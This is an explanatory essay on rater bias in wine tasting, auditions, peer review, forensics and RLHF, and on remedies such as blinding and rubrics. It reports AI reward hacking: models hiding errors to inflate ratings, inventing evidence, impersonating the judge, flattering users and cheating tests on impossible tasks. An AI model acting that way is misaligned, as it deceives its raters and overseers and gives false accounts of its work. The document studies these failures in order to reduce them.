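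Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a more general result about raters who see only part of what a model has done. Let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of a way of behaving, $\pi$, and let $A(\pi)$ be its value as it appears to the rater. Training on the rater's choices finds the behaviour $\hat\pi$ with the highest apparent value, so $A(\hat\pi)$ is at least as high as $A(\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the behaviour that is really best. If $\hat\pi$ is worse than $\pi^*$ in reality, then $V(\hat\pi)$ is lower than $V(\pi^*)$, and it follows that

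$$A(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi) > A(\pi^*) - V(\pi^*)$$

Suppose the best behaviour is worth 6 points but the rater gives it 5, while the behaviour that training produces is worth 4 but the rater gives it 7. The rater underrates the first by 1 point and overrates the second by 3.

This gap can widen in two ways. The model may make bad work look better than it is, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, for example by hiding the error messages from a failed software installation. Or it may spend effort reassuring a rater who would otherwise underrate good work, which they call *overjustification*, for example by filling the screen with unnecessary logs. The result assumes that raters choose sensibly given what they believe, so it doesn't depend on raters favoring long or confident answers. The exception is a rater who knows exactly how the model tends to behave and reasons perfectly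 from that. Such a rater would value it correctly on average, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

### Newer models and AI judges

Two experiments from 2026 used newer models, but both replaced the human rater with an AI model. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, and its reward depended almost entirely on how far it moved an AI juror towards conviction. When the juror started out sceptical, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

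Rewarding persuasion didn't have to produce so many made-up claims, since logical arguments also went with larger changes in the juror's opinion. But the reward made no distinction between a good argument and an equally persuasive false claim. The models also became worse at recognising their own made-up claims during training, unlike the shop chatbot, which seemed to keep track of the facts. Some of the false claims may therefore have been mistakes that training made more common.

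Wei and colleagues tried to fix this by teaching the models to spot invented evidence. The models learned to do so almost perfectly, but used misleading tactics about as often as before. Subtracting points whenever an AI auditor caught a misleading tactic reduced the use of such tactics by more than half, though the models also became less persuasive. Lies and distortions were harder to remove than threats and pressure. As in the shop, what the models knew mattered less than whether their reward depended on the truth.

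The second experiment suggests that even a judge with all the relevant information can be misled. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge saw the full problem and the full visible solution. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the judge lacked nothing comparable to the missing passage.

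Accuracy on new problems rose at first, peaking at about 73%, above the 67% the judge achieved when it solved them itself. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to insert comments written as if by the judge, use authoritative language and declare difficult problems flawed. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

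A human marker would probably notice if a solution included its own verdict, so these tricks may not work on people. But the experiment still shows that a judge who has the relevant information must also be able to work out the truth from it, and keep doing so as the answers change. Wen's raters also had the passage, but only three minutes to search it.

Neither 2026 experiment establishes how often ordinary RLHF misleads human raters, and both used models much weaker than today's strongest. More capable models could change the result in either direction. A model that can usually find the right answer can earn its reward by giving it, as in the repaired reading test. But when such a model is wrong, an expert may need far longer than three minutes to find the mistake.

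## What the cases share, and which errors training would find first

Tasters, listeners, reviewers, examiners and people rating AI answers all responded to things that had no bearing on quality. The size of the effect and the strength of the evidence varied a lot.

| Cue | Effect | Did expertise help? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red dye in white wine | Experts found weaker white-wine odours | Unclear, though experts were more accurate overall | Good for descriptions, weak for scores |
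| Stated price of a wine | Drinkers enjoyed the same wine more at $90 than at $10 | No experts took part | Moderate: 20 volunteers |
| Look, brand and price of a loudspeaker | Ratings barely changed when the sound did | Apparently not | Moderate: small groups at one company |
| Musicians' movements | Silent video often predicted winners better than sound | Inconsistently | Mixed: some replications failed |
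| Famous author | 22.5% of reviewers rejected the paper, against 65.3% for an unknown author | All the raters were experts | Strong for one paper; other studies found smaller effects or none |
| Padding in a review | 0.56 points more on a seven-point scale | Unclear | Strong: 458 raters and controlled content |
| Story about a fingerprint | Four of five examiners changed their conclusions | Partly: a supposed verdict swayed students more than examiners | Mixed: larger tests found weaker effects |
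| Dice rolled before sentencing | About eight months after a 9, five after a 3 | All the raters had legal training | Fairly good: a meta-analysis found similar effects |
| Longer AI answer | Wins about 56% of votes when one standard deviation longer | No comparison | Many votes, but length may go with quality |
| Confident AI answer | Raters reported fewer errors, with no sign that there were fewer | No comparison | Moderate: researchers checked few answers |
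| AI answer that agrees with the user | Raters chose it more often | No comparison | Moderate: mostly correlations |

Outside experiments, most of these cues often accompany quality, and they seem to affect raters most when raters have little other information. Expertise usually reduced random error in studies that measured it, but there is much less evidence that expertise reduced the effect of a cue.

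### Why practice doesn't remove the cue

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was best known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for his work on the skill of people such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must be regular enough for the available cues to predict the outcome, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players have both, but people who pick shares have very little regularity to learn from, however long they practise. They also warned that experts can feel just as confident when neither condition holds.

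These conditions explain much of the difference in accuracy between the cases. The ridges on a finger hardly change over a lifetime, so fingerprint comparison is a regular task, and examiners made very few false matches in tests. But they rarely learn for certain who left a print at a real crime scene, so nobody corrects their wrong exclusions, which were much more common than false matches. Harman's trained listeners could practise on sounds with known faults. A reviewer who recommends rejecting a good paper usually hears nothing more about it, and wine has no correct score for a judge to learn.

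The conditions explain immunity to cues less well. Feedback teaches someone to distrust a cue only if the cue is sometimes wrong during practice. A taster who guesses at thousands of wines and then reads the labels will find that every red-looking wine was red, and will trust colour more. The taster would learn to distrust colour only if some of the practice wines were dyed.

AI training can produce answers that mislead raters the way dyed wine misled tasters. A person who writes a long, confident, well-referenced answer has usually had to learn something first, so raters are right to treat these features as signs of knowledge in human writing. A language model can produce them easily, and training rewards it for doing so. The features therefore become less reliable signs of knowledge as training proceeds, and a rater who gets no feedback will not find out.

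### Choosing the best of a hundred

How much a shared bias matters depends on how hard something searches for high scores. In the simplest kind of search, *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes several answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose it picks from 100 answers with scores

$$s = q + 0.5\,c + e$$

where quality $q$, the cue $c$ and random error $e$ are independent and each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Unlike the cue in the first section, this one varies by degree, as length does.

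The variance of the scores is 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25, so their standard deviation is 1.5. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winner a score of 3.76. Quality supplies 1 of the 2.25 units of variance, so the winner's average quality is 3.76 / 2.25 = 1.67. Its average cue is half that, 0.84, because the cue has half the weight. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the general rule that quality and noise contribute to a high score in proportion to their variances.

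Averaging many raters removes $e$ and leaves a variance of 1.25:

| | One rater | Random error averaged away |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's score | 3.76 | 2.80 |
| Winner's quality | 1.67 | 2.24 |
| Winner's cue | 0.84 | 1.12 |

Averaging scores from more raters raises both the winner's quality and its level of the cue by a third. The reader still benefits unless each unit of the cue does more harm than two units of quality do good. With one rater, the winner's score overstates its quality by about 2.1 points, mostly because of luck. After averaging, it overstates quality by 0.56 points, all because of the cue.

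Choosing from more answers improves quality only modestly. With one rater, going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises the winner's quality from 1.67 to 2.57 and its cue from 0.84 to 1.28.

### When training can move each feature

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so some features may move much further than others. RLHF charges a price for drifting from the starting model, and for small changes this price grows roughly with the square of the distance. Let training shift average quality by $\Delta q$ and the average cue by $\Delta c$, and let $k_q$ and $k_c$ measure how easily each one moves. Training then maximises

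$$\Delta q + b\,\Delta c - \frac{(\Delta q)^2}{2k_q} - \frac{(\Delta c)^2}{2k_c}$$

The maximum is where one more step in either direction gains as much as it costs:

$$\Delta q = k_q \qquad\qquad \Delta c = b\,k_c$$

If raters give the cue only 0.2 times the weight they give quality, but the cue is ten times easier to move, it shifts twice as far as quality does (0.2 × 10 = 2). A bias that looks minor in the ratings can therefore produce the most obvious change in the trained model.

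The trained model is worse for readers than the original if each unit of the cue cancels more than half a unit of quality. Even then, most of the rise in the score would come from quality, which adds $k_q$, while the cue adds $0.4k_q$.

If a feature is normally distributed across the starting model's answers with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\beta$ is the penalty on drift, then the ease is $k = \sigma^2/\beta$. Features that already vary a lot are therefore easier to change. For example, a model's answers to one question may run from 50 words to 1,000 while nearly all of them contain the same mistake. Training can then change the length much more easily than it can correct the mistake.

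In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that, when the pressure is weak, the change in any feature is approximately its covariance with the reward (how strongly the two rise and fall together) divided by $\beta$. A cue can therefore grow even if raters give it no weight, as long as it tends to accompany something they do reward. A behaviour that the starting model never shows has no variance, so this kind of training can't amplify it. The paper also proves a similar result for best-of-n sampling.

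### A likely order

These results suggest that four properties decide which errors training would exploit: the cue's weight $b$, its ease $k$, its consistency across raters, and the chance that somebody notices the problem and penalises it. Consistency matters because training responds to the average across raters, so opposite tastes cancel. Noticing takes time, so it has little effect on which cues grow first but a large effect on which ones remain.

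The ranking below is an inference from these properties and the earlier experiments. Nobody has measured all four for the same raters and the same model.

| Expected order | Weight | Ease | Consistency | Chance of being noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Length | Moderate | Very high | High | High |
| 2. Format | Small on Arena after allowing for length | Very high | Varies with the task | High |
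| 3. Confidence | Probably substantial | High | Probably high | Low without checking the facts |
| 4. Agreement with the user | Moderate | High if the user states a view | Fairly high | Low in one conversation, higher across many |
| 5. Apparent expertise | Uncertain | High | Lower among specialists | Moderate, since people can look up a reference |
| 6. Hidden errors | Indirect | Low | High for errors that nearly everyone misses | Very low |

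Training would find length first because every answer has a length, and a model can change it by small amounts without knowing anything about the subject. Confidence is nearly as easy to change, since a model can delete "I think" and leave the rest of the answer as it was. Agreement with the user should come a little later because it matters only when the user reveals an opinion, though placing confidence before agreement is little better than a guess. Jargon, equations and references probably impress some raters more than others, as Eriksson's meaningless equation did.

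Hidden errors are different because no rater prefers them. A model gains from one only when a wrong answer is easier to produce than a right one and the rater can't tell them apart. It also has to learn such errors topic by topic, whereas a habit of writing at length works on every topic. Hidden errors should therefore appear last, and they should persist longest because raters don't penalise mistakes they haven't noticed.

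### Length in the early record

The oldest evidence fits the top of the ranking well. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained small Llama models with RLHF on three sets of preferences and measured how much of the improvement came from longer answers.

| | WebGPT (web questions) | Stack (technical questions) | RLCD (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | Human raters | Forum upvotes | Automatic |
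| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT's raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance. Yet length accounted for about half the variation in the reward model's scores for answers to the same question (0.72² = 0.52), and for nearly all the reward gained in training. The reward model favoured length more strongly than the raters did because length was an easy pattern to learn from noisy data. Singhal and colleagues found that the model learned little from most comparisons, and that its most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer answer.

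Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, almost matching the 58% achieved by ordinary RLHF. AI models judged these comparisons and may favor longer answers. But picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, even though those answers were longer than the trained model's, so training for length must have improved something else too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it added description instead.

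### More pressure, less quality

Answers can get longer without getting worse. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which further gains in the measured score reduce true quality, and Gao and colleagues measured it using an AI model in place of human raters. They had a large "gold" reward model label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models. Because the gold model could easily score any answer, they could track its score throughout. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

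For best-of-n sampling, the gold score closely followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta' d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the drift from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta'$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

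The best-of-100 calculation can't produce such a fall, because in it more search always improves quality. Gao and colleagues make the same point about their own formula for noise and conclude that something else must be involved. One possible cause is that quality has a ceiling. A fully correct answer can still be made longer or more flattering, so further optimization strengthens only those cues.

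More data delays the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted drift. If data is the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by about 22%. Allowing more drift than the data supports risks over-optimisation. They also compare reward optimisation to picking the best of a series of independent normal draws from noisy feedback, which is essentially the calculation above and gives some reason to take it seriously.

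Both studies define the gold model's scores as correct, so they measure how badly the smaller models predicted those scores but not the effect of a bias that human raters share.

### What happened after developers noticed length

Length bias has been well known for years, so recent reward models are a good test of the fourth property. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined four reward models at or near the top of a standard ranking and one older model. Using school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with a short correct answer and with a wordier version of that correct answer. The older model favoured wordy answers. Several of the newer ones penalised them, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove length bias, and had apparently overcorrected.

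The bias toward confident answers had been corrected less. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers, and all five models preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also still favored agreement with users. On questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, it favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and confidence biases by removing a single direction from the model's internal activity. When they tried this for agreement, it also made the models less likely to favor users' correct suggestions.

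These results fit the ranking, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) fits it less well. The researchers rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more list-like, and asked online raters to compare the versions. The raters slightly disliked these features overall. The average correlation between a feature and their choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. Raters did like lists, which suggests that format influences them more than Arena's figures imply. The reward models scored jargon more favorably than the raters did, so training could increase apparent expertise sooner than human preferences alone would predict.

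Much of that preference may come from the training data, where people chose the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs in which only one answer had it, perhaps because it was also better in other ways. The reward models seem to have learned to reward the jargon itself. All four learned from the same set of comparisons, so other reward models may behave differently.

Correcting for one cue can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open factual questions dropped from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who tested only those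 would have thought the correction had worked.

The formula that penalizes each feature's shift separately doesn't predict this, because in it a shift in one feature doesn't affect the others. A connection could arise in two ways. Hedges take up words, so a penalty on length is partly a penalty on hedging. Or the developer may allow a fixed amount of total drift, so that less drift in length leaves room for more in other features. In the example with a cue weight of 0.2, removing the cue's weight while keeping total drift the same would move quality 18% further, and any remaining minor cue would grow in the same proportion. The first explanation seems more likely here, since the researchers fixed the penalty on drift rather than the total drift. They also looked for a rise in flattery and found no significant change.

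### The flattering GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. Users had posted examples of the model praising bad ideas and encouraging doubtful decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

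These ratings came from users of the product, so the episode is weak evidence about paid raters or experts. Users have a stronger reason to reward agreement, because the opinion is their own. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training is more likely to produce flattery when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, but they have not tested this.

Even without users' ratings, reward models often favour agreement. For each of a set of prompts containing a false belief, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples then increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as their theory predicts. A developer who checked only the average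 across all prompts could therefore miss the ones where agreement increased.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The public noticed quickly because the flattery was extreme and many people saw it, so a milder version might have lasted much longer.

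### Errors where reviewers look least

Length, flattery and overconfidence leave traces that people can measure once they know what to look for. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about mistakes without such traces. They consider a plan to have AI systems do the research meant to keep more advanced AI systems safe. They argue that much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear test of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding whether good behaviour in an experiment predicts good behaviour in use.

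If a model learns such tasks from human approval, training will correct the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike those people are used to spotting, and that copies of one model may repeat the same mistake across many papers. Ten studies that all rest on one false assumption would look like ten independent pieces of evidence. None of this requires the models to intend any deception.

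Whether training that removes visible mistakes improves the work depends on what replaces them. In an invented example, a model makes ten visible and ten hidden errors per hundred outputs, and reviewers catch 90% of the visible errors and 10% of the hidden ones. Training then removes the errors they caught. In the middle column, right answers replace all of these errors. In the last column, hidden errors replace a third of the visible errors that training removed.

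| Per 100 outputs | Before training | Right answers replace caught errors | Hidden errors replace a third of caught visible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden errors | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Errors reviewers catch | 10 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Errors reviewers miss | 10 | 8.2 | 10.9 |

In both cases, errors become concentrated where reviewers don't look, but reviewers miss more errors than before only in the second case. This happens once hidden errors replace more than two of the nine visible ones. Reviewers couldn't tell from their own results which case had occurred, because they would catch about 80% fewer errors in either case and might reasonably conclude that the model had improved.

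There is little direct evidence on how often this replacement happens. The higher false positive rate in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is consistent with replacement, but the reward there only imitated hurried raters. Bowkis and colleagues make a theoretical argument and give no estimate. They also acknowledge that many current errors are easy to catch. One of their examples is that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible programming tasks 45% of the time.

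Human researchers also write for reviewers' approval, and science has still made progress. Bowkis and colleagues reply that later experiments usually expose earlier mistakes, whereas a mistaken judgement that an advanced AI system is safe might be discovered only after the system has done serious harm. This reply is persuasive for the most dangerous systems but less so for everyday work, where someone will eventually run the faulty program or follow the bad recipe and find the mistake that the rater missed.

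## Blinding, repeat tests, rubrics and outside checks

Developers can reduce some rating errors by keeping the same raters and changing the *protocol*, the rules that set what a rater sees, in what order, with what help and with what checks. Orchestras, police laboratories and AI companies have all tried this, with mixed results.

### Auditions behind a screen

Blinding hides a cue from raters. In the equation for ratings, it makes the cue $c$ the same for every candidate, so its weight $b$ no longer affects how candidates compare and nobody has to measure it.

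Between the early 1970s and the late 1980s, most major American orchestras began using a screen to hide candidates from the jury in the first round of auditions. Some also rolled out a carpet to muffle footsteps that could reveal a candidate's sex. At others, the personnel manager might ask a woman to take off her shoes and then supply the footsteps himself.

*Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) tested whether the screens helped women. Its best-known result is that a screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50% and increased her chance of winning a final severalfold. Goldin and Rouse had audition records for 7,065 musicians at eight orchestras, but both estimates depend on far fewer people.

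In the full records, compared with men, women did slightly worse behind a screen than in view of the jury. Goldin and Rouse suggest that screens attracted weaker female candidates, though they could not confirm this. So they focused on musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen. The table shows the share who advanced or won. It leaves out preliminaries that led to a semifinal because the numbers for those rounds were tiny.

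| Round | Women, screen | Women, in view | Men, screen | Men, in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal | 28.6% of 112 | 19.3% of 93 | 20.2% of 247 | 22.5% of 187 |
| Semifinal | 38.5% of 65 | 56.8% of 44 | 36.8% of 68 | 29.5% of 44 |
| Final | 23.5% of 17 | 8.7% of 23 | 0% of 12 | 13.3% of 15 |

The 50% probably comes from the first row, where 28.6 is about one and a half times 19.3. The comparison in the finals is between four successes in 17 attempts and two in 23. In the semifinals, women did worse behind the screen.

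After adjusting for the year and other factors, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen helped women relative to men by 11 percentage points in these preliminaries, with a standard error of 6.7. In the finals the estimate was 33 points, with a standard error of 18. Neither estimate is two standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimated effect on being hired was about one point and could easily have been due to chance.

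Goldin and Rouse also tested whether women did better in finals with a screen than without one, and got a p-value of 0.042. Jonatan Pallesen objects in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* that the same table contained at least eight tests, and that correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.33. The statistician Andrew Gelman, quoted in The College Fix's *New research pokes holes in famous study on gender bias*, called the data "too noisy to form any strong conclusions". Goldin and Rouse had warned in their abstract that the standard errors were large, but many retellings left the warning out. Noisy data don't show that the screen had no effect either, as The Japan Times' *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019) points out.

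A newer French study has better evidence that juries respond to a player's sex. Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, analysed 1,339 performances at 13 orchestras, all from the second round or later. They expected the effect to depend on the instrument, because most trombonists are men and most flautists are women. Their regression implies the following ratios between a woman's odds of advancing and a man's, where 1 means equal odds:

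| Share of women among the instrument's players | Behind a screen | In view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Juries that could see the players favoured whichever sex usually plays the instrument. When a screen hid the players, the rarer sex did better. Parodi and colleagues think this is because a woman who keeps playing the trombone despite discouragement tends to be unusually good. Each effect favours women on some instruments and men on others, so a study that averaged over all instruments could miss both. The orchestras did not choose at random when to use a screen, so the evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, but the pattern is hard to explain without some bias.

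The Hubble Space Telescope's organisers removed identifying information from proposals for observing time. According to The Japan Times, women's proposals then succeeded more often than men's for the first time in 18 years of records, and researchers from lesser-known institutions got more time. These findings only compare results before and after the change, so other changes may have contributed.

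An orchestra can justify using a screen at auditions without proof of bias, because a screen is inexpensive and the jury can still hear the music. Blinding works less well when raters can infer what it hides. The wine experts in the black-glass experiment guessed the wrong colour from the smell of oak, and a grader who knows an AI model's style may recognise its writing.

The bigger problem for AI answers is that length and confidence are part of the text, so a developer can't hide them from judges as easily as the model's name. Another model could rewrite all the answers to the same length and tone, but this might change their content. For example, if the evidence is weak, changing "this is probably safe" to "this is safe" would make a correct answer incorrect.

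### Evidence first, story second

Some information is useful but should not influence the first look at the evidence. For example, a fingerprint examiner eventually has to see the suspect's print. Under *linear sequential unmasking*, the examiner first studies the crime-scene mark alone and records what is visible and how certain it is. The examiner sees the suspect's print only after that, and the rules limit later changes to the first record. According to Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the FBI's laboratory emphasized this order more after the Mayfield error, partly because an official inquiry had found circular reasoning.

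The rule protects the first judgement almost by definition, since nobody can be influenced by information they haven't seen. It is less clear whether it protects the final one. Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, showed 252 people involved in death investigation the same autopsy photographs of four gunshot deaths. They also randomly gave participants background stories and scene photographs suggesting either suicide or homicide, before or after the autopsy photographs. Participants recorded a conclusion after each stage.

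Participants who saw the autopsy photographs first and the suicide story second initially recorded 66 conclusions of homicide, but only five remained after the story. Across all four cases and both kinds of story, final conclusions matched the story 74% of the time when it came last and 52% when it came first. Participants seem to have given more weight to whatever they saw last, and seeing the physical evidence first didn't make them resist the story. Nearly half of the possible answers were missing, which makes these percentages less certain.

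These changes may have been justified. An investigator can't tell from a wound in the back of the head whether a security guard shot herself behind a car or police shot her as she raised a gun, so the investigator also needs an account of what happened. But a court that has the conclusions from before and after the change can tell how much the account added to the evidence from the body.

Showing people irrelevant information after they had completed a rating scale, rather than before, did not reduce its effect in Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), *Bias is persistent*. The 308 participants, most of them without experience of the task, used a standard scale to estimate a fictitious prisoner's risk of reoffending, then chose how closely to follow the result. Those who saw irrelevant facts about the case, whether before or after completing the scale, followed its result less closely than those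 who never saw them.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride argued that this was too pessimistic. In their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere still called the broader method promising. They described the order of information as one core part of it. The method also includes measures such as explicitly considering alternative explanations. The safest rule is to withhold irrelevant information altogether and to use staged disclosure for information the rater will eventually need.

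A rater could solve the problem, or at least write down what a good answer must contain, before reading the model's answer. The rater would then have a recorded opinion to compare with a persuasive wrong answer, and the developer could ask the rater to explain any change of mind. This takes longer, and it doesn't help much if the rater can't solve the problem.

### Repeats and known answers

Blinding and staged disclosure are meant to prevent errors. Other safeguards help an organiser find raters who make them. One is to show a rater the same item twice without saying so, as Hodgson did with wine. A developer could repeat one comparison in 20 and swap the two answers the second time. A rater who picks the left-hand answer both times is either responding to its position or guessing.

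A second method is to include items with known answers. If a rater accepts 30% of wrong answers, a test with 20 wrong answers estimates that rate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 200 wrong answers, the standard error falls to about 3 points. A small test can therefore catch a rater who isn't reading the answers, but it can't reliably rank two competent raters.

Raters may take more care if they recognise a test. *Unbiased review of digital diagnostic images in practice* describes software designed to avoid this in hospitals. In a pilot study, its developers filed seven chest X-rays known to show lung nodules under fictitious patients and mixed them into the evening workloads of six radiologists. An AI company can hide its tests more easily, because its raters already see a stream of unrelated answers.

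Repeat tests measure only consistency, so a rater who always prefers the longer answer will pass. Questions with known answers can expose such a bias, but only if those answers don't come from raters' opinions. If a company's experts all mistake confidence for correctness and also write the answer key, the one rater who notices the mistake will lose marks. Even with a correct key, an organiser may assume that a question nearly everyone fails is a bad question, and delete the best evidence of a shared error.

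Test items also go out of date. Raters who can spot the mistakes of last year's model may miss those of a model that has since trained on their ratings. New test items should therefore include recent outputs whose errors someone has independently confirmed.

### Two versions of the same answer

An experimenter can directly measure how much a cue affects judgments by using *matched pairs*, two versions of an item that differ only in that cue. The original and padded conference reviews were matched pairs, and so were the undyed and dyed white wines.

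In the first section's worked example, a cue worth 6 points let the worse answer win 72 to 70. Suppose the cue is length, and a developer who doesn't know about the 6 points has raters score short and padded versions of 200 other answers. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 5, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 7. Averaging 200 differences reduces this to 0.5, so the developer will probably estimate the length bonus at between 5 and 7 points. Subtracting 6 from the long answer's 72 leaves 66, so the better answer wins with 70.

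Now suppose that a confident tone adds 5 points and nobody has measured it:

| Answer | Quality | Length adds | Confidence adds | Rating | Rating minus length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, cautious, right | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Long, cautious, wrong | 66 | 6 | 0 | 72 | 66 |
| Short, confident, wrong | 66 | 0 | 5 | 71 | 71 |

The correction would shift training from favouring the long wrong answer to favouring the confident wrong answer, so readers would be no better off. The length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested had a similar effect.

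The developer can measure confidence next, but somebody has to think of each new cue. To find candidates, the developer can compare the model's answers before and after a round of training, list the features that changed most, and then make matched pairs for those.

Subtraction also assumes that the bonus is the same for every answer. A bonus measured on answers of 100 to 300 words may be wrong for a 2,000-word answer. Subtraction fails too if a cue makes raters less sensitive to quality, as with the loudspeakers, so developers should test each cue on both right and wrong answers.

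### Splitting the judgement into parts

A rubric replaces one broad question, such as which answer is better, with several narrow ones. This should reduce random error, because raters no longer have to decide for themselves what matters. It may also reduce bias, since a confident tone influences a rater's general impression more than their judgment of whether a dose is correct.

The evidence for the second claim is mixed. In *Blind to the Truth*, 467 people assessed a victim's statement in a sexual abuse case, and background information did not affect their scores on four specific criteria. But the raters of conference reviews gave the padded versions higher marks on all four qualities they scored separately. This may be because the conference's criteria, such as how thoroughly a review covers a paper, left more room for a general impression to influence the scores. If so, a rubric would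 work best when each item covers something a rater can point to.

Researchers also use rubrics to train models on tasks without a single right answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical questions with an AI grader that used a separate rubric for each question. On a health benchmark, the model scored up to about 30% higher than one trained with a grader that gave only an overall score. But the benchmark also uses rubrics, so part of the gain may come from the model getting better at satisfying rubrics in general.

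The 2026 comparison in the first section is a reason for caution about rubrics, because only the judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model. Either the other judges missed real improvements or the model had become worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

To see how a model could become worse in this way, suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the right diagnosis, 3 for advising a hospital visit and 2 for warning about a drug interaction. A doctor's clear answer might earn all 10, but so would a nearly useless answer that lists 12 possible diagnoses, sends every patient to hospital and warns about every common drug. The rubric's writer can subtract points for wrong diagnoses, but only after thinking of this trick. A rubric written before training will cover the faults of earlier answers better than the faults that training later produces.

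Experts also use their judgement to set a rubric's weights. If they overvalue thoroughness, they can give it too much weight, and every grader who follows the rubric will consistently repeat that preference.

### Checks outside the judge

A developer can check some work without asking for anyone's opinion, using methods whose results aren't affected by a famous name or a confident tone. A computer can run a program against tests, a laboratory can test whether a molecule does what its designer intended, and a proof checker can verify a theorem.

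Proof checkers are the strictest outside checks. Mathematicians write the theorem and the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies that each step follows from the previous ones under fixed rules. A human referee may get tired during a long proof or trust a step that looks routine, but the program checks every step.

A formal proof lets a referee leave the step-by-step checking to a computer. This matters more now that AI models can write long technical proofs and conferences such as STOC receive about twice as many papers as before.

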